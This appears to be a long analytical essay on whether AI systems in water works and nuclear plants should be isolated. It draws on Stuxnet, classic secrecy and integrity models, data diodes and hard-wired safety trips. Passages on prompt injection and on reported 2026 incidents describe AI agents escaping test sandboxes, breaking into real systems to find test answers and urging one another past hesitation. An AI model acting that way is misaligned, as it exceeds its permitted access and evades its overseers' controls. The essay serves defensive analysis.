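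Nathaniel Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, gave an example of unwanted outbound traffic. In 2022 his team was monitoring the networks of companies that had volunteered for a government programme when it noticed a Chinese-made security camera on one control network sending regular signals abroad. The team then found similar cameras at most of the participating companies, with hundreds on some networks. Some cameras appeared to be sending encrypted video to servers the team suspected were hostile. These networks had no air gap, and their owners had installed the cameras themselves without knowing about the traffic.

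Gleason wanted engineers to assume that some attackers will get in, and to design systems that keep working when they do. He also told the subcommittee that his laboratory's funding agreement had expired the previous Sunday. The sensors were still collecting data from the companies' networks, but his analysts could not legally look at it.

Energy Central's *What are the unlearned lessons from Stuxnet* (2025) criticizes the hearing for dealing almost entirely with networks. Stuxnet used them only to reach the controllers, where it changed the control logic and supplied false readings. The criticism is a little unfair to Zetter, whose written statement describes the attack on the controllers at length. But the members asked mostly about government agencies, funding and foreign hackers, and hardly at all about how a plant would notice that its controllers were giving it false information.

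## What one-way connections stop and what they let through

The attackers at Natanz needed an outbound path to learn about the plant and an inbound path to deliver the worm. A plant can close just one direction by using a link that only carries data out or one that only carries data in. These options fall between a two-way link and an air gap. The right choice depends on whether leaked data or bad incoming data is the greater danger to the plant. Computer scientists worked out rules for both problems in the 1970s.

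### Secrecy and integrity

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the American research organisation MITRE, developed the Bell–LaPadula model for military computers that held both secret and unclassified files. It gives a secrecy level to every subject (a user or a running program) and every object (such as a file). A subject may read an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's, and may write to it only if the object's level is at least as high as the subject's. Without the rule on writing, a program cleared to read a secret file could copy it into a public one. In the full model, a level combines a classification, such as "secret", with a set of topics, such as "nuclear". One level is at least as high as another only if its classification is at least as high and its topics include all of the other's.

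Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed these rules a few years later to protect data from corruption. His levels rank programs and data by integrity, meaning how far people can trust them. In the strict version of the Biba model, a subject may read only objects whose integrity is at least as high as its own, and may write only to objects whose integrity is no higher than its own. These rules keep trusted programs from taking in untrusted data and prevent untrusted programs from altering trusted data.

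A system that follows both the secrecy and integrity models lets data flow from A to B only if B's secrecy level is at least as high as A's and B's integrity level is no higher than A's.

Suppose the example water works gives its control network level 2 on both scales and everything outside level 1. The control network gets the higher level because its drawings are confidential and its dosing commands have to be right. Bell–LaPadula then lets data enter the plant but not leave it, while Biba lets data leave but not enter. Sending a turbidity reading to a hosted model breaks the secrecy rule, and accepting the dose that the model calculates breaks the integrity rule. If the plant applies both rules strictly, no data can move in either direction, so the plant has an air gap.

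In practice, plants make exceptions. An engineer might decide that the river's turbidity is no secret and let those readings out, or test a new version of the dosing model and then treat it as trusted. The protection depends on how sound these decisions are. A high integrity level also doesn't guarantee that data is true, since a fouled sensor inside the plant counts as trusted even when its readings are wrong.

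### Lampson's confinement problem

A hosted dosing model can't calculate a dose without the plant's readings, so the plant can't withhold them. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can let someone else's program work on confidential data without that data reaching the program's owner.

He pointed out that such a program can harm its customer by doing the job badly or by leaking information. Bad work produces wrong outputs, which the customer can use as evidence to claim compensation, but a leak generally leaves no sign. At a water works, compensation would not undo the harm to people who had drunk badly treated water, but the difference in evidence still applies. The laboratory might notice a bad dose but would not notice that someone had copied the pump records.

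Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

- Storage channels, such as a file that the program writes and its owner reads later.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, which the owner has to see and which could contain coded information.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the workload of a shared computer.

The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson called this "quite impractical", because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead that the program keep no memory from one use to the next and that the customer determine everything it puts into the legitimate and covert channels. A trusted operating system would enforce this. If enforcement was too demanding, the customer could accept some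 leakage and limit the amount. Lampson thought a standard format for bills could reduce the leak through them to a few bits or tens of bits. But he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

A waterworks that runs its model on site controls the operating system and can at least try to apply these rules. With a hosted model, the provider controls the operating system, so the waterworks has to rely on the provider's promises about what happens to the readings.

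Lampson's requirement that the program keep no memory is also hard for AI systems to meet. Dosing models like K-water's learn from a plant's own data, and CISA warns that a model may retain process measurements in statistical form after training. A supplier who takes such a model away to improve it may therefore also take some information about the plant, even if the plant never exported a reading.

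### Data diodes and push-based export

A data diode is a hardware device that lets data pass in only one direction. In a common design, a light source on the sending side shines into an optical fibre that ends at a light detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source and the sending side has no detector, so no password, software flaw or wrong setting can make data travel backwards.

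A firewall sits on a cable that can carry data both ways, and its software filters what passes through. A rule that allows only outbound connections usually limits which side can start an exchange but lets replies in, because most network programs need them. Stuxnet's servers could have sent new code in those replies. An attacker who steals an administrator's password may also be able to change the firewall's rules.

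The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify*, a July 2026 guide to isolating vital systems, rates properly designed, configured and maintained diodes above standard network gateways. The agency calls separation that exists only in the settings of shared network equipment "minimally effective" and accepts it only as an interim measure.

Diodes cause problems because many programs begin an exchange with a handshake, in which each side confirms that it has received the other's message. A diode blocks the reply. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly deployed diode can disrupt a plant's operation in this way. The usual solution is to put a computer on each side of the diode. The one inside the plant answers the handshake and sends the data through the diode, and the one outside reassembles the data for its users. The inside computer gets no confirmation that a message arrived,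 so it may send everything more than once.

In push-based export, the plant sends selected data out on its own schedule, so outside systems don't have to log in and fetch it. The supervisory system in the water works might copy the latest readings every minute to a server outside the control network, where the AI system reads them. CISA and other agencies recommend this arrangement because the AI system then needs no lasting access to the plant. Although the plant starts each transfer, replies can still come back over an ordinary two-way link, so a plant that wants to rule them out also needs a diode.

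### What can still leave through an outward diode

A diode pointing outward prevents anyone from using the link to change a set point, load a new PLC program or send instructions to malicious software inside. A report like the beacon's could still get out, because the diode transmits whatever the inside computer gives it. Malicious software that controlled this computer could send a description of the plant's controls along with the pump readings. The recipient could not reply over the link, but would not need to if someone could carry in an attack later, as at Natanz.

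CISA considers network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information especially valuable to attackers because they remain useful for a long time. It also warns that collecting a plant's operating data in one place can help an attacker plan more precise physical damage. A plant that exports data for an AI system should therefore send only the measurements the system needs and keep its engineering files inside.

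The plant can also limit the size of the export, which is a version of Lampson's limit on leakage. Suppose the water works sends 200 four-byte readings a minute, or about 1.15 megabytes a day. If the equipment at the boundary enforces this limit, a thief can get no more than that through the link, but a day's allowance could still hold the text of a thick novel. Size limits therefore work better against the theft of large archives than against the theft of a short, well-chosen report.

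Analogue wiring can restrict the flow much further. An analogue wire typically carries a single measurement, such as a pressure, as an electrical signal, which leaves very little room for anything else. The drawback is the amount of wiring, since exporting 200 measurements this way would take about 200 wires. EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, lists analogue interfaces among the one-way methods for passing data from the systems that operate a plant to a separate area for maintenance, monitoring and diagnosis.

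### Four designs for the water works

The table compares what each design allows over the link itself. It leaves out laptops and USB sticks, which people can carry in or out under any of these designs.

| Design | Theft of plant data | Remote commands | Model updates | Outside monitoring | Usefulness of the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-way link | Possible | Possible | Over the link | Possible | A hosted or on-site model can advise or act |
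| Outward only | Possible | Blocked | By hand | Possible | A hosted model can advise through a person; an on-site model can also act |
| Inward only | Blocked | Possible, but the sender gets no response | Over the link | Blocked | A hosted model gets no readings; an on-site model can advise or act |
| No link | Blocked | Blocked | By hand | Blocked | Only an on-site model works |

The inward-only design suits an organisation that cares most about secrecy. A standard US security control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(7) One-Way Flow Mechanisms*, gives the example of a classified system that can import data from an unclassified one but cannot export data to it. The inward-only design is probably the worst of the three restricted designs for a waterworks. An attacker who already knew the plant could send it harmful commands, and outside specialists could not see the effects. The link could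 also bring in text that an on-site language model treats as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection.

An outward-only link lets specialists keep monitoring the plant without letting anyone use the link to interfere with it. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that data diodes may keep some information flowing while a plant is otherwise isolated.

The drawback of a one-way outbound connection is that a hosted model can only advise. The dose it calculates appears on a screen outside the control network, and an operator has to enter it at the plant's own display, which makes the operator the inbound path. A careful operator can reject an absurd dose, but entering settings by hand is slow. If K-water's system produced one new setting for each of its eight processes every one to five minutes, an operator would have to enter between 96 and 480 settings an hour.

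An on-site model inside the boundary can act without this delay and keep working if the outward link fails. However, someone has to carry in each new version of the model, which reopens the kind of inbound path that Stuxnet used. The Australian Signals Directorate lists infected removable media among the risks of isolated systems. It adds that the computers that check such media for malicious code may themselves miss updates, so the checks become less reliable the longer the isolation lasts.

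For most waterworks, an outward-only link with an on-site model is probably the best compromise. A false command can hurt people within hours, whereas stolen data usually becomes dangerous only when someone finds a way to use it. The compromise works less well for a utility that runs unstaffed sites remotely, because remote control requires an inbound connection.

### One-way boundaries at American nuclear plants

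The nuclear industry has the best-established example of this approach. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires operators of power reactors to protect the digital systems that support safety, security and emergency preparedness. Its Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one acceptable method, but operators can also follow other guidance that the NRC has approved.

The NRC's draft of the guide's 2023 revision divides a plant's networks into five security levels. Level 4 contains the digital equipment most important to safety and security. As in the Biba model, data may flow only from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, so less trusted computers can receive readings but cannot send anything to the most important controls. The NRC prefers hardware that enforces this direction, with a transmitter on the more secure side and a receiver on the less secure side. It also accepts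 complete digital isolation of a device, for example by using analogue signals at important points.

The same draft tells operators to deny attempts by lower-level equipment to start communication with important higher-level equipment, but it allows exceptions if the operator justifies them with a security risk analysis.

The NRC also states that a diode alone does not provide adequate protection. Attackers can get around it through suppliers, portable media, wireless connections or physical access to the plant. Stuxnet probably entered Natanz through contractors, which supports this warning. The NRC therefore wants further measures that detect unauthorised changes and help the plant recover from them.

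The NRC recommends several safeguards to ensure that updates to equipment behind a diode contain no known malware and have not been altered in transit. These checks would not be enough for an AI model. A scan for known malware can miss a new program, such as Stuxnet when it first appeared, and an unaltered model can still choose the wrong doses for muddy water. The water works would also have to test how the new version behaves before letting it control a pump.

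In March 2021 the chairman of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised the difference between hardware and software in a letter to the head of the agency about one-way links "not implemented in software". According to Gavrilas (2023), in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*, NRC staff reviewed the concerns and recommended that Guide 5.71 refer to separate guidance on computers in safety systems, so that reactor designers would know which protections they could build in from the start. The 2023 revision included these references, but Gavrilas mentions no new requirement to use hardware.

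It is hard to measure how well the nuclear approach works. According to NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026), no plant has ever filed a report under the special provisions for cybersecurity events. Plants have instead reported incidents through the general safety and security procedures, so the absence of special reports is weak evidence that attacks or failures have been rare.

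The rules are becoming more flexible. In March 2026 the NRC issued a licensing framework designed for advanced reactors that lets plants choose between the existing cybersecurity rule and a newer one, which ties the required protection to the possible consequences of an attack. The June proposal would offer the same choice to new applicants under the older licensing rules. It responds to a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the regulator to reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC says operating reactors will maintain their cybersecurity plans.

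The NRC also wants to remove about 19% of the security controls in Guide 5.71, so that plants focus on safety and security rather than general "cybersecurity hygiene". Its explanation of the cybersecurity changes does not mention data diodes or one-way flow, so the cuts may not affect the boundary between the levels. Public comments closed on 27 July 2026.

Plants that choose the newer rule would have more freedom over their boundaries. NRC's draft guide *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) still places the most critical systems at the highest security levels, but it makes diodes optional, as operators "may" use them to limit a network's boundary. Operators of plants that use AI, autonomous operation or remote operation would have to confirm that the network design is sufficient through two analyses, one of what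 an attacker would have to do to cause harm and one of the individual systems. Remote access must not give attackers a path for any stage of an attack that leads to an accident or an intrusion.

This approach makes sense for a reactor that could release very little radiation even if an attack succeeded, but it is harder to inspect. An inspector can trace a cable and check that the hardware sends data only one way, whereas an analysis of possible attacks is reliable only if the operator has thought of all the important paths.

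## Whether the Stuxnet argument carries over to AI systems

Stuxnet seems to offer a simple argument for isolating AI systems in power stations, water works and other critical plants. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. An outside party that can draw data from a plant and send instructions in can do more precise harm than one that cannot.
2. Stuxnet is evidence of this.
3. An AI system on a network has both an outbound and an inbound path in ordinary use.
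4. Removing these paths removes more risk than it adds.

Therefore, operators should isolate such AI systems.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, because the first three premises only give reasons to think that the paths are dangerous and leave out what a plant loses by closing them. But if those three premises fail, operators have little reason to isolate their systems.

### Precise harm and the evidence from Natanz

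Premise 1 is plausible on engineering grounds alone. An attacker can stop a waterworks just by breaking something important, but making it fail in a chosen way while the displays look normal requires knowing how that particular plant works. The best source for that knowledge is the plant's own data.

An attack can be more precise without doing more harm. Stuxnet had nothing to damage on most of the computers it infected, whereas criminals who locked only Colonial Pipeline's office computers led the company to shut down the whole pipeline. Premise 1 therefore matters most for plants that a state might want to sabotage. It is a weaker reason to isolate AI systems at a small town's waterworks, where the most likely attacker wants a ransom.

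Premise 2 holds only in part. If the officials who spoke to Sanger were right, data from the beacon helped make the worm precise. Stuxnet is much weaker evidence about sending instructions in, because the sabotage needed no live link. Stuxnet supports the more modest claim that an outsider who gets detailed data out of a plant and later gets code in can do precise harm. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid is better evidence for the danger of a live connection.

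The modest claim is a problem for advocates of isolation, because Natanz already had an air gap. Its history is evidence that the two paths are dangerous and that disconnecting the network does not remove them. Advocates can reply that the paths at Natanz were slow and took a lot of effort to use, whereas a connected AI system provides fast, easy ones. Whether that reply works depends on premise 3.

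### The link that a hosted model needs

A hosted model meets premise 3 by design. If the example water works pays for one to set its coagulant dose every minute, it sends the provider readings and accepts an answer 1,440 times a day. By comparison, the NSA waited months for the beacon's report.

Turbidity and pH readings also reveal much less than the beacon's map of the controllers. But a hosted language model that helps engineers check control programs or wiring diagrams would receive data much closer to what the beacon collected.

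The provider is not an attacker, so the argument also requires a way for someone else to get the data. Other users of hosted models have had their data exposed like this. In November 2026 Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, warned customers about a break-in at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. The attackers had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's customer workspaces, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*. The customers had given their text to Notion, but it leaked from Notion's supplier. A water works that checks only the company it signs a contract with could have its data exposed in the same way.

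Robert Lee's company, Dragos, tested for such leaks. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises the study. Between July and November 2026, researchers sent roughly two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials. Third parties later visited the addresses and used some of the credentials. Dragos reported evidence that providers had been broken into and that companies reselling access to models had looked at customers' prompts without permission. The two million figure is the number of prompts sent, so it doesn't show how often prompts leak.

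Attackers can also exploit the inbound side of a link. Mittwald, a German web-hosting company, built an interface that let customers connect their AI assistants to their accounts. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in this interface, compromised 56 customer projects and went undetected for eight days. Mittwald suspects that the attackers used AI themselves, because they sometimes needed only seconds between steps, but it gave no other evidence. The attack did not require the customers' assistants to do anything wrong, because the attackers came in through the interface built for the assistants.

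How much an intruder could do through a plant's AI link depends on what the plant accepts from it. A dosing model returns one number, and the supervisory system can reject any number outside a fixed range. An intruder could do far more through an AI agent, which carries out a series of actions by itself towards a goal and may have permission to change set points, open files and send messages.

Premise 3 is also too broad. K-water's planned language model will exchange data with treatment plants in both directions, but over a closed network with K-water at both ends. If a plant has a data diode that only lets data out, there is no inbound path over that link. The premise is true of hosted models and of on-site models that someone outside can reach, and the case for isolation is strongest for these systems.

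### How incoming text can become a command

Ordinary control software keeps instructions and data apart. It stores a turbidity reading as a number and treats it only as a measure of cloudiness. A false reading can cause a dosing model to choose the wrong dose, but it normally can't make the model perform a different task. A language model, by contrast, receives everything as text, including its developer's rules, the operator's question and the document the question is about. It has learned to follow instructions in text, but it has no fully reliable way to tell whose instructions they are.

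Prompt injection uses an inbound path meant for data to give a model commands. Suppose a water works has a language model answer routine emails from suppliers, and one email contains an instruction to include the plant's network diagram in the reply. If the model can open the diagram and its replies go out without review, it may send the diagram.

Biba's integrity rules cover this mistake, in which a trusted program reads something less trustworthy than itself. The plant could follow the rules by letting the model read only checked documents from inside the plant. Or it could treat the model as no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy text it reads, and give it no power to change or send anything important. The second option is safer for a model that reads email, though it rules out much of what makes an agent useful.

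Attackers already write phishing emails that carry hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as the usual bait for people. The security company Barracuda found such emails, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

In February 2026, Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, was using a system built on Anthropic's Claude to sort reports from its users. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown person reportedly used prompt injection, combined with another weakness, to obtain credentials for publishing Cline's software. Someone then used one of these credentials to release an unauthorised version, which installed a separate AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers without their consent. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), from the grith.ai blog, reports about 4,000 downloads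 in eight hours. Cline withdrew the release and cancelled the credential that day. It called OpenClaw non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had been exposed.

The leaked credential was only a short string of characters, so a daily limit on outgoing data, like the one the water works might set on its exports, would not have stopped it from leaving the company. It then gave its holder a way into thousands of other computers. A plant that installed its updates from a USB stick could have received the bad update too.

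The Cline case involved a software company, so it doesn't prove that prompt injection can move a valve. The risk also depends on the kind of AI. Prompt injection doesn't work on K-water's dosing models because they don't read text. K-water's planned language model will read manuals and diagnostic reports. The closed network will reduce the number of people who can give it text, but the people who write and deliver those documents will still be able to.

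### Carrying in a model that nobody can read

To use an AI system in an isolated plant, engineers have to carry the model in, as they do with PLC programs. They can read a PLC program step by step and compare it with the approved version. But a language model's file consists almost entirely of numbers, often billions, which are adjusted together during training. Engineers can't read through them and work out what the model will do when, for example, the river turns brown. CISA lists this lack of explainability as a risk because it makes errors harder to diagnose and systems harder to audit.

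To find out how the model behaves, the plant has to run tests, and it can test some models much more thoroughly than others.

K-water's dosing software uses four measurements. If its model used only the current readings, and each could take 100 distinguishable values, there would be 100 million combinations. A computer testing 1,000 a second would finish in about 28 hours. Engineers could then confirm that no combination produces an absurd dose, although they still wouldn't know whether every dose was right.

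Nobody can test a language model on every possible input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word messages. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. CISA adds that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input doesn't always produce the same response. A model can therefore pass a test and later fail the same one.

An operator who brings a language model into an isolated system therefore has to trust the people who trained it, much more than they would have to trust the developers of a PLC program or a small dosing model. Testing reduces the trust required but can't replace it, and an air gap has no effect on it.

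### What isolation can't fix, and what it still does

Isolating a plant from outside networks does not correct errors made by an AI model already running inside it. An on-site dosing model can work without an outside connection, as Stuxnet's sabotage did. Training has already fixed how the model chooses doses, so if a storm brings water unlike anything in the training data and the model sets the coagulant dose far too low, an air gap will not correct it.

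This objection refutes any claim that isolation makes an AI system safe. A separate check, preferably one that doesn't depend on the model, has to catch a bad dose. But the objection doesn't weaken the case for isolation as a defense against harms that require an outside connection.

Isolating an AI system limits how much attackers can steer it from outside. Attackers who tamper with a model before it reaches an isolated waterworks have to decide in advance what it should do there. Like Stuxnet's developers, they can't watch how the plant responds and send corrections.

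Isolation also makes theft harder. An on-site model may be stored alongside years of operating records, and without an outside connection, a thief needs someone to carry them out, knowingly or not.

The third benefit is that isolation can limit the spread of a bad update. K-water has its control system at 44 plants. If they all relied on a single hosted model, one bad update could affect every plant within minutes. With separate on-site copies, K-water could install an update at one plant and watch the results for a month before carrying it to the next. The copies would still share any fault that was in the model from the beginning, so all 44 could make the same mistake in the same kind of storm.

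### AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had reached other companies' computers from test environments that should have been closed off. Both companies were testing how well their models could break into computers, and the models had weaker safeguards than the versions customers use.

OpenAI's models had no direct internet access, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they got past the isolation controls, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. In an update to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also accessed four accounts on four other services.

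The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to leave one another messages. One agent paused after writing in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but it went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. The weakness resembles prompt injection, except that another AI system wrote the instruction.

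The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198. Operators at a plant could accidentally give an agent a task it can't complete, such as keeping the water below a certain turbidity when a broken filter makes that impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help in such situations.

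OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, they got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

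Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their aims match what people want. However, the oldest of the three models carried on after recognising that it had reached real systems. Another correctly suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Only the newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

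Models can also misbehave when they are connected on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave one of the same models internet access for a separate test. The model took a series of unauthorised actions during that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Neither laboratory's test environment had an air gap. OpenAI relied on software controls and left a narrow network connection so that the models could install software. Anthropic's environment was said to be closed but was not, like the supposedly separate control networks that McGurk's teams kept finding connected. The incidents are strong evidence against relying on software barriers alone or on untested assurances, but almost no evidence about how an AI agent would fare behind a physical gap.

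Software barriers can also be hard to repair. OpenAI strengthened its network isolation after the July incident. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company's agents left a closed test environment again in September, and that it paused training for a second time.

These tests probably overstate the danger from a model in ordinary service. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual setup and instructions, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but had not run it on these tests. It later found that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. A plant that runs an agent behind a barrier would be wise to monitor the agent there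 too.

### How a plant's AI system differs from Stuxnet

Iran never chose to run Stuxnet, and the attackers had to get it past an owner who would have removed it at once. A water works chooses its AI system, decides what the system may control, tests it and can switch it off. This is a real advantage, and it makes the comparison with a state's weapon seem strained. But when staff install an AI system that can act, they connect it to the readings and the set points, whereas the attackers behind Stuxnet needed years to get that close to the equipment. An attacker who later gains influence over the AI system would therefore already have much of the access needed for an attack.

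Stuxnet also had a fixed aim, so a change to the plant could defeat it. A narrow dosing model is similarly limited because it can only choose doses. An agent built on a language model is more general and can work out new steps as it goes, as OpenAI's agents did, so it might adapt to a changed plant without any message from outside. An air gap protects a plant partly by stopping attackers from steering their software, so it will work less well against software that needs little steering.

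The third difference is that Stuxnet's developers meant to do damage and worked hard to hide it, while a plant's AI system is more likely to do harm by mistake. CISA warns of model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. For instance, if the water works switches to another coagulant, a model trained on the old one may keep calculating doses for it. Nobody is hiding such an error, so the plant's laboratory has a good chance of catching it. But it can also happen at plants that no state would bother to attack.

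The 2026 incidents fall between malice and error. The attacks were side effects of attempts to reach another goal, according to Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at the equipment maker Siemens Energy. In an opinion piece for the trade magazine POWER, he argues that operators of critical infrastructure should treat the incidents as near-misses. He worries most about the speed of AI, which can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while operators take months to discover an attack and recover.

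Side effects of this kind can occur outside a plant or inside it. An air gap closes the network route an agent would need to search other companies' computers for an answer, whatever its reason. It does not stop an agent from cutting the coagulant dose too far because its operator asked it to save money, since all of that damage happens inside the plant.

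## Safety controls that work without the network or the AI

A storage tank overflows if a pump keeps filling it past capacity, whether the command came from an intruder, an AI agent with the wrong goal, or a dosing and pumping model that responded wrongly to a storm. A plant can therefore guard against the overflow without first working out the cause. Non-networked safety controls can limit the damage from an AI system's bad decision, though they don't improve the system's decisions.

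### From relief valves to safety computers

Engineers can rank these controls by how little they depend on software.

A relief valve works without a network or an AI system. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure in the pipe is high enough to push it open, which lets fluid out. In the example water works, a relief valve on the main would protect the pipe if the AI system ran the pumps against a closed outlet. The valve's setting can be changed by hand with a spanner, but not over a network.

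A hard-wired trip shuts down equipment through an electrical circuit, without a program. Suppose a waterworks has a float switch near the top of its storage tank. Rising water lifts the float, the switch opens a circuit, and the inlet pump loses power. The rule is built into the switch and wiring, so anyone who wants to change it has to go to the tank or the electrical panel.

A manual switch has no software, but an operator has to decide when to press it, usually by looking at a screen. If the screen wrongly shows a normal water level, the operator has no reason to act. A manual switch therefore works best next to a gauge that doesn't take its reading from the supervisory system.

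A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings a process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. The logic can be a simple relay but is often a special PLC with its own program. The system can apply rules too complicated for one switch, such as stopping the chlorine pump if the water has stopped flowing. It counts as non-networked only if it has no connection to the plant's other computers.

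Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017), a presentation from a company that makes control equipment, orders the protections by how far a process has strayed from normal. First, an alarm gives the operator a chance to respond. If the reading keeps rising, the safety instrumented system shuts the process down. Mechanical devices, the simplest of these protections, act last, and if they fail, no other protection remains to prevent the accident.

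### What a control must not share

A safety control protects against a failure only if that failure doesn't also disable it. The control must therefore share no sensor, logic, power or network with the system whose failure it guards against.

In the tank example, if the trip uses the same level sensor as the AI system, a sensor stuck at "half full" makes the AI system overfill the tank and keeps the trip from acting. If the trip is a few lines in the PLC that runs the inlet pump, anyone who can change the PLC's program can remove the trip. A shared power supply can fail and disable both the trip and the AI system, so engineers often wire a trip to stop the pump when power is lost.

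A shared network lets an outsider change the safety limit itself. In her testimony to Congress, Zetter quoted a 1997 report by a White House advisory committee on telecommunications, which warned that an intruder could dial into a substation and reset a breaker to tolerate more than the equipment behind it could withstand. The breaker would still trip, but too late to save the equipment.

It is hard to make a safety system completely independent of the control system. One flood can disable both sets of sensors, and one technician can make the same wiring mistake in both systems. Using one language model to help write both the control program and the safety logic could also put the same error in both. Official guidance already advises against letting language models make safety decisions during operation, and the risk of a shared error is a reason to keep them out of the design of a trip too.

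### What the control room saw at Natanz

While Stuxnet sabotaged the plant's machines, it sent the control room recorded data from normal operation. According to Langner, the same false values also reached any alarms that ran as software.

Iran's centrifuges broke down so often that each one had fast-acting valves to cut it off from its neighbours when it started to vibrate, and each enrichment stage had another valve to release excess pressure. But the older version of Stuxnet infected the controllers that ran this protection system, so the sensor signals, safety logic and valve commands all passed through equipment the attackers had taken over. They could then use the protective valves to trap gas, and Langner thinks they also made the rising pressure look normal to the devices that should have released it.

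The false data would not have affected a device that responded directly to the gas pressure, though such a device might have been hard to build for a process that runs close to a vacuum. An independent trip looks more practical against the later version, which changed the centrifuges' speed. Zetter gives the normal frequency as 1,064 hertz. The worm raised it to 1,400 hertz for 15 minutes and, 13 days later, dropped it to 2 hertz for 50 minutes. A speed sensor wired to its own trip could have caught both changes if the engineers had set both a lower and an upper limit.

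Sanger reports word circulating through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, that the Iranians eventually distrusted their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. This is hearsay, but the response makes sense because a person standing beside a machine doesn't depend on its controller for information. The agency also had cameras at Natanz to follow events between inspections. According to Sanger, they showed some wreckage and workers removing centrifuges that had previously seemed to be running well.

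An AI system that read the control room's data would have received the same false values as the operators. A model trained to spot anomalies would have found none, because the values had been recorded while the plant was running normally. An AI system that controls equipment could make matters worse. If somebody feeds it a false low reading for a water tank, it will add more water. Adding a separate sensor helps, but adding a second model to check the first doesn't if both use the same reading.

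This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. Zetter also described a 2009 collision in Washington, in which a metro train hit another stopped at a station. The sensors that should have detected the stopped train failed, and the driver saw it too late. Nine people died and 80 were injured.

### How often the tank overflows

Bad commands can make a tank overflow. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure*, Tudor (2025) said that hacking groups linked to Russia attacked a water treatment facility in Texas in 2024 and caused a tank to overflow.

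A safety control that fails independently of the AI system can make accidents much rarer. Suppose that once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year, the AI system at the water works gives a command that would overflow the tank, and that the hard-wired level trip fails once in every 100 times it has to act. If the two failures are unrelated, the expected rate of overflows is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years.

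Suppose the plant uses a networked trip instead, and one bad command in ten also disables it. An intruder might send both commands, or an AI agent might treat the trip as an obstacle and disable it. In the other nine cases, the trip still fails once in 100 times. The rate becomes 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109 a year, or one overflow in about 92 years. Overflows are almost 11 times as frequent, although the AI system makes no more mistakes and the trip is no more likely to fail on its own.

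These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real plant. The table varies them to compare two ways of improving the networked trip.

| Trip | Bad commands that disable it | Other failures when it has to act | One overflow expected in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-wired | None | 1 in 100 | 1,000 years |
| Networked | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | About 92 years |
| Networked, with better parts | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | About 99 years |
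| Networked, but harder to disable | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | About 500 years |

Making the trip ten times as hard to disable gains about 400 years, while making its parts ten times as reliable gains only about seven, because the shared failure accounts for most of the risk.

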